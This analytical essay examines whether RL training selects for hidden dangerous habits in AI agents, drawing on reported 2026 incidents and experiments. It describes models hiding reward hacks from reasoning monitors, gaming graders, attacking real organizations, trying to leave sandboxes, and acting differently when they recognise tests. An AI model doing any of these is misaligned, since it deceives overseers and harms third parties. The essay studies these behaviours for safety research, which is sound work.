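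Abrich repeated the last action in correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks. In six of them, the repeat made an extra change to the stored data, and the checking program still passed the run. In 36 runs of WorkArena, which tests agents on business software, Abrich filled in an extra, unrequested field. The checking program accepted all 36 when it checked them once after submission.

Training on these rewards would neither discourage nor encourage a duplicate payment request, because the reward is the same with or without it. An agent that already sends duplicates would keep sending them, so this is damage that the score doesn't measure rather than exposure that training selected for. Training could favor duplicates if they came from a more general habit that raised the score. For example, an agent that repeats every uncertain request might complete more tasks when the first attempt sometimes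 fails. Abrich's test shows what a score fails to measure, but finding out whether agents learn to exploit that gap requires a training run.

In AppWorld, Abrich fixed the problem by adding a check on the number of new records for each affected type of task. The revised programs rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct solutions.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

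Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which are quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The model left 11.2% of its reward hacks unmentioned at the start and 36.4% by the end. Features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common.

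The first two percentages are shares of the hacks, so they don't measure how often the model hacked. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common and mentioned ones fell by about 10%. That would mean the model mostly added unmentioned hacks and gave up few of the mentioned ones.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, because it removes the reward for leaving hacking out, much as the definition of selected-for exposure requires. It is weaker evidence about the hacking itself, since the reported comparison covers only what the model wrote.

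The run shows that training on a score can reinforce both a habit and hiding it. If the deployment agent wrote a line such as "skipping the copy to save time", developers would have a warning long before any data was lost. Penalizing that line could remove the warning without changing the habit.

### Why researchers need to test the model before RL

An agent that takes a dangerous shortcut after RL may have taken it before RL too. The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, help measure how much RL changed the behavior, because many of them keep two scores. The agent sees one score, and the hidden one also counts unsafe behavior. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports scores for a puzzle in which a box blocks the way to the goal. A careful route scores 43 on both measures. Pushing the box into a corner, where it gets stuck for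 good, scores 45 on the visible measure and 35 on the hidden one. The shortcut therefore gains 2 visible points. Skipping a backup also brings a small gain, but it does harm only when data is lost, while this shortcut lowers the hidden score every time.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the puzzles into text and gave them to language models. In one puzzle, a short path leads through a forbidden area, and the visible score penalizes the agent for using it only when a supervisor is present. Without any training on the puzzles, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible score and 13.39 on the hidden one. If Çağatan and Zhao had trained this model on the puzzle and tested it only afterward, they could have blamed their training for a gap that already existed. (Its developers had probably used RL on other tasks, so the gap may still have come from RL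 of some kind.)

Çağatan and Zhao did train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them before and after RL. The gap appeared only after RL, and they conclude that RL produced it. This is much better evidence than a test after training alone, but before RL the small models scored very badly on everything, and a model that can't find its way across a grid can't take the shortcut either. RL taught the models to do the task and to take the shortcut at the same time, so the comparison shows when the behavior appeared but not whether the shortcut's extra reward caused it.

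Another puzzle shows that a high reward can be misleading evidence of selection. An agent earns points for passing arrows on a race track and is supposed to complete laps. The models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, this earned about 22 points on the visible score and about zero on the hidden one. Completing laps would have earned more even on the visible score, about 50 points. The trick scored higher than wandering around, and the models never tried a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. The failure came from poor exploration, not from a score that rewarded the trick more than the intended behavior.

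In a third puzzle, the agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. Most of the small models mistook water for the goal. The agent lost a point for each step, and stepping into the water ended the episode, so going straight into the water scored better than wandering for a long time. RL therefore reinforced the mistake and made the failure worse, so neither ignorance nor reward fully explains it alone.

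RL worked well on a puzzle that tests whether agents cope with a changed layout. The models began with strongly negative scores and improved steadily at every size. The visible score in that puzzle already includes safety, so training rewarded the models for avoiding the danger.

A good result before RL can also be misleading. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an object to collect. Developers who train such a model and then see it avoid the tile might think RL had made it resist shutdown, when RL might only have taught it what the tile does.

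Findings about what RL does to one model may not hold for another. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, and OpenAI developed a test of whether RL makes models care more about pleasing whatever grades them. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the test to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) presents a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This is closer to what the question about hidden risk requires than comparing two checkpoints, because many things change between them.

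### Frequent shortcuts and rare disasters

The shortcuts learned in these experiments earned reward often, and researchers could measure the harm without waiting for an accident. In the box puzzle, the designers left the harm out of the visible score, so no number of episodes would make the score reflect it. The experiments show that RL can favor behavior whose harm the score leaves out, but none of them involved a disaster too rare to appear in training.

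Making models cheat less often may not reduce this risk. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a deployment agent that skips an optional backup isn't cheating. It does the task, breaks no rule and honestly earns the points for speed, so a test for cheating could pass it on every deployment before the one that loses the data.

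## What investigations of AI incidents found about training

In 2026, several AI models took harmful actions on real computer systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported four such incidents. It looked for their causes, including in the models' training, and published its findings in September. Anthropic identified two faults. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model explains away evidence that it is on the real internet. The other was *recklessness*, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even though this could do harm.

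Tests before release had not revealed the risk. Claude Mythos 5 was the model in the worst of the four incidents, yet in its system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, Anthropic had rated the model's behavior as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. When Anthropic later simulated the conditions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%. This large difference had barely affected the scores used to judge the models, so the risk was hidden. It is harder to tell whether training had selected for it.

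### Did the model fail to see the danger?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. On that interpretation, Mythos 5 was like a deployment agent that mistakes a dangerous deployment for a safe one. The company was still analyzing the incidents at the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September it revised its view and concluded that the models had been too ready to believe they were in a simulation and too willing to risk harm to finish their task.

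Experiments for the September assessment explain the change. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said that 79% of the pieces probably did. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized evidence that the system was real in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the target was real. This raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. Explicitly stating that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan, but in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

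If the model had simply misread its situation, correcting the misreading should have changed what it did. But the lack of change doesn't show that training had rewarded the behavior, because ordinary brittleness can include failing to act on a danger the model can recognize.

Anthropic also found that the model tended to continue whatever it had been doing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. RL on long tasks could teach this persistence by rewarding it, but the model might also have it before RL, because language models first learn to continue a text in the way it began.

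### Searching the training record

Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely during training, so it searched old transcripts. A language model looked for episodes in which the model being trained recognized a constraint, argued its way around it and then violated it. This table shows the share of episodes it flagged early and late in RL, with the change in percentage points:

| Model | Early in RL | Late in RL | Change |
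|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 2.1% | −2.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 2.0% | −1.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.6% | −0.3 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |

The habit was present throughout but did not become more common. RL should have made it more common if it had consistently earned extra reward and nothing had counteracted it.

A rarer pattern looked more like the incidents. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or application was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. Within that subset, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late.

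Anthropic also tested checkpoints in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, with five runs of each. Another model graded severity from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5's mean score fell from 4.4 early in RL to 1.9 midway and 1.7 near the end. Mythos 5.1, a newer version of Mythos, began at 1.9 and ended at 1.6. Anthropic concluded that RL did not appear to encourage biased reasoning directly, and it found no single root cause.

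This is good evidence against the simplest version of the selection story, in which each round of RL makes the model a little more reckless. It does not rule out that some tasks rewarded recklessness, because a trend shows only the combined effect of everything in training. Suppose flawed tasks raise a model's severity score by 1 point while the rest of training lowers it by 3. Developers would see the score fall by 2 points and might conclude that training works against the habit, even though the flawed tasks account for 1 point of the remaining severity.

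For Opus 5, the rate of mild biased reasoning in training stayed almost the same, while severity in the tests fell by more than half. The rate in training is therefore a poor guide to the severe form, and Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the two are related.

A habit's frequency also doesn't show how much extra reward it brings. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for a violation. Where that was correct, the violation didn't lower the reward and may have saved work, as skipping a backup does. Anthropic could measure the extra reward by comparing attempts at the same task with and without the violation.

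OpenAI made a similar comparison for a harmless habit. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI traced this to a reward model, a network that scores outputs during training, which it had built to encourage a "nerdy" personality. Outputs that mentioned such creatures scored higher than similar outputs that did not. This premium was easy to find because the habit was common and obvious. Researchers have far fewer examples to compare when a habit appears in only one episode in 4,000.

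The search may also have missed some cases, because a convincing excuse can mislead the model that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, but about 50% when it could not see the model's written reasoning. The model that searched the training transcripts looked for bad excuses in the same kind of text. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, though METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has agreed to examine the incidents with access to transcripts and employees.

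### Changing the training instead of watching it

Many things change between checkpoints, including the model's capability. An experiment that changes part of the training and compares the resulting models can rule out everything the models have in common as the cause of any difference between them. Anthropic reports two such experiments.

Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments (tasks with their scoring rules) that encouraged reward hacking. It tested the variant in a simplified simulation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The assigned task was impossible to complete honestly. The variant attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, did so. Anthropic made the attack easy to carry out, so the difference reflects willingness more than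 skill.

This is the best evidence in the assessment that rewarding one habit can raise the risk of a much worse one. In the controlled experiments on shortcuts, models mostly learned the behavior that the flawed score rewarded, but here a willingness to cheat on training tasks carried over to an attack on a third party.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The error bar runs from roughly 26% to 52%, which is about as wide as 50 runs would give. If each production model also had 50 runs, a model with a true attack rate of 6% would show no attacks about one time in 20.

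The larger uncertainty is whether anything similar happened in ordinary training. Anthropic deliberately trained the variant with a large amount of reward hacking, which shows what such training can do but not what it did to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 never carried out this attack, although it behaved worse than any other production model in the replication of the other incidents. If training with less reward hacking had caused that recklessness, one might expect Mythos 5 to have carried out this attack at least a few times.

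Anthropic nevertheless suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some production models are more willing than others to leave a *sandbox*, the closed environment in which an agent is supposed to work. It believes that removing exploitable environments from training helped its recent models, but it has not confirmed the cause. Its results for two kinds of simulated test make a single cause look unlikely:

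| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

If differences in reward hacking explained both how often models tried to leave the sandbox and how often they took severely harmful actions, the models should rank in roughly the same order on both measures. Mythos 5 did badly on both. But Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox in 70% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none, while Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions slightly more often than Sonnet 4.6.

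Anthropic warns against reading the rates too precisely. An AI auditor ran the tests and tried to draw out bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Anthropic also doesn't know how often models in ordinary use encounter the conditions that led to these actions, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions.

The second experiment tested whether biased reasoning could be reduced by training on more of what Anthropic calls alignment environments. In these, a legitimate obstacle may make the task impossible, and the model then earns reward only if it accepts failure and leaves the obstacle alone. Anthropic started from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's RL, where biased reasoning had a mean severity of about 5.2. The added training lowered the mean to about 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same checkpoint, scored about 4.1.

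Because both models started from the same point, this comparison is stronger than one between unrelated models. But there was apparently only one finished model on each side, so chance could explain part of the gap. The result shows that training can weaken the habit, but it doesn't show where the habit came from. Alignment environments reward the model for stopping and also give it practice with impossible tasks, so they should help whether earlier training had rewarded recklessness or had never taught the model what to do when a task can't be solved. The networks trained to hedge options raised the same difficulty, because a new training objective reduced their losses by teaching them more about extreme events.

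### How Anthropic chose the released version

Anthropic chose Mythos 5 from two versions of the model. It trained the first with early alignment environments, and the second without them and with a penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. The company now considers removing the alignment environments a mistake.

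This resembles a company choosing among candidate agents based on usability, with tests that barely detect the danger. Employees may have preferred the second version because it asked fewer questions and kept working on difficult tasks. If the same tendency also made it reckless, then both the training reward and the people choosing the model favored the risky habit. In the clinical experiment described earlier, a small penalty for each question likewise led a model to ask too few.

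However, the version could have been more usable for reasons unrelated to its recklessness. Anthropic also made both changes at once, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the penalty for questions from that of the missing alignment environments. The case is still valuable because it identifies a specific reward that could have favored the habit, which the search of training transcripts did not do. Training a third version with both the alignment environments and the penalty would begin to separate the two effects.

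### Better behavior or better recognition of tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models, with internet access deliberately left on. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was among 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

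Nine out of 43 is 21%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions online that later agents found and used, and AISI says most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. So the count is weaker evidence of a general tendency than nine separate decisions would be.

AISI's explanation partly fits brittleness. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. Training may cover impossible tasks poorly, a gap that Anthropic's alignment environments are meant to fill. But the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

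AISI researchers later recreated the challenge in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They report that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker results. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one training run or one company's flawed environments fully explains the attacks. It doesn't favor either explanation much, because companies that train agents in similar ways could all select for the same hidden risk or leave their agents unprepared for the same situations.

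Newer Claude models did better in the replication of the incidents, where Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have made the newer models safer, or they may be better at recognizing evaluations. If the second explanation is right, the fall in Opus 5's severity score during RL could also be misleading, because the model might have been learning to identify tests.

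Earlier evidence makes this a serious possibility. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, suggested that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* notes that the model did not write these suspicions down, so reading its reasoning would not have revealed them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that they were especially common in tests of whether the model would resist shutdown and in tasks that gave it a lot of autonomy. A misleadingly good result would matter most in those tests.

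But recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's replication, the model had expressed a belief that something was fake in every run with a severely harmful action. In 76% of the harmful runs with Mythos 5, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but claimed that the people it met were bots or actors. Everything was simulated, so the model's beliefs that something was fake were correct, unlike those in the original incidents.

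The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and took severe actions less often when they did, which is some evidence that training improved them. The evidence is weaker because written reasoning doesn't reliably show what a model has recognized. A model might recognize an alignment test and behave well without mentioning the test.

Bad behavior in a simulation is easier to interpret than good behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of a problem even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 gave the same justification on the real internet, so we can't assume that models will stop using it when the danger is real.

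Newer models do not always behave better than older ones. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. If GPT-6 Astra recognizes tests at least as well as its predecessors, that ability did not make it behave well.

### Safer on average and worse at the extreme

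Claude Mythos Preview, released before Mythos 5, shows how a model can become more dangerous without any selection for danger. Anthropic's system card reports that it improved greatly over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Yalvaçer notes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic said Mythos Preview posed the greatest alignment risk of any Claude model, even though it was the company's best-aligned model so far by every measure reported. Anthropic's explanation was that the model rarely acted recklessly but was extremely capable when it did.

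The expected damage from recklessness depends on how often a model acts recklessly, how often it succeeds and how much harm each success does, so it can rise even if training never rewards recklessness. Suppose an older agent tries something reckless in one task out of 1,000, succeeds 2% of the time and destroys data worth 10,000 points when it does. The average damage is 0.2 points per task. A newer agent tries in only one task out of 5,000, but it succeeds half the time and destroys ten times as much data because it has access to more. Its average damage is 10 points per task, 50 times as much, although it is reckless only a fifth as often.

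Autonomy has a similar effect. The runs in the four incidents that Anthropic investigated lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the one with Mythos 5 included almost 1,900 actions. If each action has an independent one in 10,000 chance of being reckless, a task with 20 actions has about a 0.2% chance of including a reckless one, and a task with 2,000 actions has about an 18% chance. Halving the chance per action lowers the 18% only to about 10%, so a company that gives a safer model much longer tasks can still have more incidents.

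Selection could produce the same pattern, because a company that chooses its agents for a high average score can get agents that are both more skilled and more exposed to rare disasters. To distinguish the explanations, researchers would have to compare older and newer models on tasks of the same length, with the same permissions and a harmful option simple enough for all of them to use. If the newer model takes that option less often, its greater capability and autonomy are enough to explain the severe incidents. If it takes the option more often, something has made it more willing to do so, and a premium is one possible cause.

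Severity scores from Anthropic's tests of biased reasoning allow a partial comparison, since biased reasoning is only one part of recklessness. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, well below the 4.5 to 5.9 of earlier production models. This fits a model that had become less inclined to misbehave but more capable of doing damage when it did. Mythos 5 averaged higher than Mythos Preview, at about 4. Greater capability alone would not explain a rise in biased reasoning, so changes in training are a more plausible cause for Mythos 5 than for Mythos Preview.

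### What reports of accidents leave out

Users also publish accounts of agents that destroy their work, such as the coding agent that deleted a company's database. These reports show that such accidents happen and can help researchers decide what to test, but they can't be used to calculate how often accidents happen, because nobody knows how many runs went without one. If the number of reports doubles in a year while use triples, the risk per run has fallen by a third, assuming that users report the same share of accidents.

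Without the runs where nothing went wrong, we also can't tell whether a habit is dangerous. Suppose 90 out of 100 reports of lost data involve an agent that skipped a backup. The reports would be the same whether agents skip the backup in 90% of all runs or in 10%. If they skip it in 90%, data loss is no more common with the habit than without it. If they skip it in 10%, data loss is 81 times as common with the habit.

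Anthropic could not calculate a meaningful incident rate, even though it had records of the runs without incidents. It searched about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million more closely and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four. Few of those runs can have combined accidental internet access with a task that gave the model a reason to use it, so the overall rate of less than one in 100 million doesn't show how likely an incident is under those conditions. In simulations that combined them, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions most of the time.

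## The case that this drift is theorized more than observed

Investigators of the 2026 incidents could not show that training had rewarded the recklessness they found. Skeptics can also doubt that training often makes agents drift toward hidden danger. They can argue that the idea rests mostly on arithmetic and on comparisons with forests and hedge funds.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would compare agents trained with and without a premium on samples that contain no disaster. As of December 2026, searches of arXiv, where many machine-learning papers first appear, found several studies of rare dangers in RL, but none that removed the premium. Companies may have unpublished results, and a relevant paper could exist outside arXiv.

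The closest experiment comes from Paul and colleagues, who adjusted a simulator to help agents learn from rare events. In one task, a simulated robot called Ant earned more points the faster it moved, but any speed above 2 carried a 5% chance of damage, which lost it many points and ended the episode. Robots trained without the adjustment exceeded this speed about half the time, and their median return across ten runs was −1,669. When the algorithm could adjust how often damage occurred during training, it settled on a rate of about 50%, and the median return rose to 674.

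At a rate of 5%, plain training must have included many damaged robots. If the unbiased-gradient objection is right, it should eventually have taught the robots to slow down. Paul and colleagues say it failed because damage was still too rare to learn from. The training method also limits the size of each update, much as PPO does, which may have weakened the effect of severe accidents.

In another version, Paul and colleagues removed chance from the sampling by running the robot both with and without the damage condition for every update and weighting the results by their true probabilities. The median return was 273. The reward for speed and the true risk were the same as in plain training, so the change in sampling made a large difference. But these robots also experienced damage far more often, so they may have done better simply because plain training had included too little damage to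 learn from.

A second robot, Half Cheetah, offers a rough contrast. In 98% of episodes it earned the most by moving at a speed of 2, and in the other 2% it could earn a large bonus by moving at 4. Plain training left it at about 2. Both robots therefore learned the behavior that was rewarded in ordinary episodes, with Ant speeding up and Half Cheetah holding steady. A premium would produce this pattern, but the robots themselves differ, and the rare event was a loss for Ant and a bonus for Half Cheetah. The evidence lacks a comparison with an Ant that earns nothing extra for speeds above 2 and faces the same damage.

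Other studies put a danger on the most rewarding path but change something other than the premium. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) places a hazard on a simulated robot's shortest route, with a penalty that strikes 5% of the time. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) varies how much data a planner has about a hazardous belt. A simulated car can cross the belt in 91 steps, with a 13.5% chance of a crash, or take a safe detour of 136 steps. A cautious planner that treated its estimate of the crash rate as exact drove into the belt when it had little data. A planner that allowed for errors in the estimate stayed safe at every amount of data. The detour was always 45 steps longer, so the experiment shows the effect of limited data at a fixed premium. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), some agents meet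 a limit on average cost while a few of their episodes go far over it, but those agents encounter the costs in training.

One reply to the skeptics is that few researchers have looked for this drift, and that their usual tools could not have found much. Uesato and colleagues argued in 2018 that plain random sampling, which they thought "perhaps 99% of the current RL literature" relied on, could not give the guarantees that highly reliable systems need. Methods for limiting an agent's losses mostly assumed that those losses would occur often. *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis et al., 2016) describes a robot that occasionally misjudges its own position and is then much closer to an obstacle than it should be. With random sampling, the robot encounters too few of these errors to learn how to respond. Researchers who seldom see a rare loss in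 their tests are unlikely to notice if training makes it more common.

This reply is only a temporary excuse for the missing evidence, because testing the mechanism takes just one danger, which experimenters can choose and simulate. Suppose the deployment agent skips half its backups. At the natural rate of corruption, it loses data about once in 20,000 deployments. If every test deployment corrupts the data, 100 tests should produce about 50 losses. Where the path to disaster is more complicated, researchers can train an adversary to steer the simulation toward it, as *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) describes.

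The missing experiment is therefore a good reason to have low confidence that selection matters in practice, but a much weaker reason to believe that selection doesn't happen, since the result could have gone either way.

### Erratic results from steady habits

A skeptic can also point to how erratic AI failures are. The same model often fails a task on one attempt and succeeds on the next, which looks more like an accident than a habit that training has reinforced. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

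error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This pattern also held between shorter and longer attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions alone doesn't explain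 it. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest ones they were no more consistent, or even less so, though this result was less clear. The researchers expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The study is good evidence that long tasks make a model's results less predictable. That doesn't count against selection, because a habit that training selected can still produce inconsistent results. Suppose the deployment agent skips every backup, and one deployment in 10,000 loses data by chance. If we score each deployment as 1 when data is lost and 0 otherwise, with 0 as the target, variance makes up 99.99% of the error. If we instead score the agent's choice, with 1 for skipping the backup and 0 for making it, the error is all bias, because the agent makes the same choice every time.

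The software task involved less outside luck. Hägele and colleagues scored each attempt by which unit tests its code passed, so differences between attempts mostly reflect what the model wrote. But an agent that never tests its code may write a different bug each time. The unit test results would then vary with the bugs without showing that the agent never tests.

Scoring choices is better than scoring outcomes, but it still doesn't show what training selected. That depends on whether the agent's average error rate changes when the premium does. If an agent skips one backup in ten, variance makes up 90% of the error in its choices, and its behavior looks erratic. But if the same agent would have skipped only one in a hundred without a premium, training selected for nine-tenths of its skipping. A brittle agent, on the other hand, might fail every time it meets an unfamiliar kind of database,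 and its error would be all bias.

Measuring that change requires training more than one agent, but Hägele and colleagues resampled fixed models. They point out that researchers traditionally apply the formula by retraining a model on new data or from new seeds. If ten training runs produced five agents that always skip the backup and five that never do, each agent's choices would be perfectly consistent on resampling, even though chance during training had determined whether it skips the backup.

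Hägele and colleagues also limit their conclusion. They believe their tasks had well-specified goals, and worry that bias would come to dominate where the training objective is wrong. A score that rewards saved minutes but leaves out lost data is one such objective. Some recent failures have also been fairly consistent. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. If we treat that as a yes-or-no choice, variance accounts for at most 18% of the error.

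### Brittleness as the simpler explanation

A brittle system can fail in any situation that training covered poorly, and such situations are common. Selection for hidden risk requires that the score omit the danger, that the risky habit raise the score, and that training last long enough for this advantage to take effect. If both could explain an accident, a skeptic will reasonably start with brittleness.

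The strength of this argument depends on how unlikely the additional conditions are. If nine out of ten training setups rewarded haste, the need for that reward would make selection only slightly less likely. Training plausibly rewards haste wherever a grader looks at the finished task, because precautions take time and often leave no trace in the result. Time limits can increase the reward for haste.

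If such premiums are strong, RL should make agents check their work less. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, and Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, measured related behavior in coding agents. The table compares their results with those of Murphy and Saenz, whose clinical model paid a small penalty for each question it asked:

| Study and training tasks | Measure | Before or early in RL | After or late in RL |
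|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, coding tasks | Different checking commands after the last edit | 2.03 | 2.53 |
| Raoof and colleagues, short programming problems | Self-correction phrases per attempt | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Raoof and colleagues, freelance tasks | Self-correction phrases per attempt | 19.7 | 8.0 |
| Murphy and Saenz, prescription refills | Questions per case | 2.8 | 1.3 |

Ye and colleagues rewarded an agent only when its code passed hidden tests. The agent's checks became more varied, and it also checked more on three outside benchmarks, although on one the increase was only from 0.93 to 0.99 commands. When the same version of the agent attempted the same task more than once, the attempts in which it wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often. The checks may not have caused all of this difference, since an attempt that is going well may leave more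 time for checking. But the result suggests that checking itself raised the agent's chance of reward in this training.

In two separate runs, Raoof and colleagues trained the same model with the same procedure on different tasks. In the run on short programming problems, the agent corrected itself more and used its tools 31% more. In the run on freelance tasks, both measures fell while the reward rose steadily from 0.54 to 0.73. On one finance task, the agent took 113 turns before training and 12 afterward, and it stopped correcting itself or consulting a database of company filings. An AI judge strongly preferred the shorter attempt.

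Those phrases are only a rough measure of checking, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes has less to correct. Raoof and colleagues describe the earlier model as stuck in loops of badly formed commands, so some of the drop was probably an improvement. They also seem to have measured the two runs on different tasks, since the same starting model averaged 0.63 phrases in one case and 19.7 in the other.

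The design of the reward can make it worthwhile for an agent to check its work. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) gave partial credit for each requested feature but no reward if the agent broke anything that had worked before. After training, the median number of steps fell from 150 to 98 on one benchmark and from 102 to 78 on another, yet the agent seemed to check more carefully. When it was asked to write a decompression program and had no reference program to compare it with, it first wrote a compressor to make its own test files.

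This shows that an agent can become both faster and more careful. But the evidence of care is selective. Mehta and colleagues concentrated on tasks that the agent had failed before training and solved afterward, where one would expect to find better checking.

Agents still sometimes finish tasks carelessly. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes an agent that submitted a compiler after passing 778 of 780 visible tests and received no credit. Without a pre-RL version of that agent to compare, nobody can tell whether training encouraged it to stop early or never taught it to continue.

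The measurements are consistent with RL encouraging checks that catch errors the grader penalizes and discouraging checks that reduce reward overall. Testing new code raises reward when the grader will test it too, while a backup does so only if the data is corrupted, which never happens in the sample. The same training could therefore lead an agent to test more and back up less. None of these studies measured a precaution whose benefit the score left out, so the rise in testing is weak evidence against selection for hidden danger. Without such a measurement, brittleness remains the better first guess for a single unexplained accident, but that is a poor reason to assume that premiums are rare.

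### Old habits against a small premium

A language model begins RL with habits it learned from text and from safety training. Much of that text recommends backups, and safety training may reward caution more broadly. Perhaps the few minutes saved by skipping a backup are too weak an incentive to change these habits. Biased reasoning did not become more common across checkpoints during RL at Anthropic, which fits that view.

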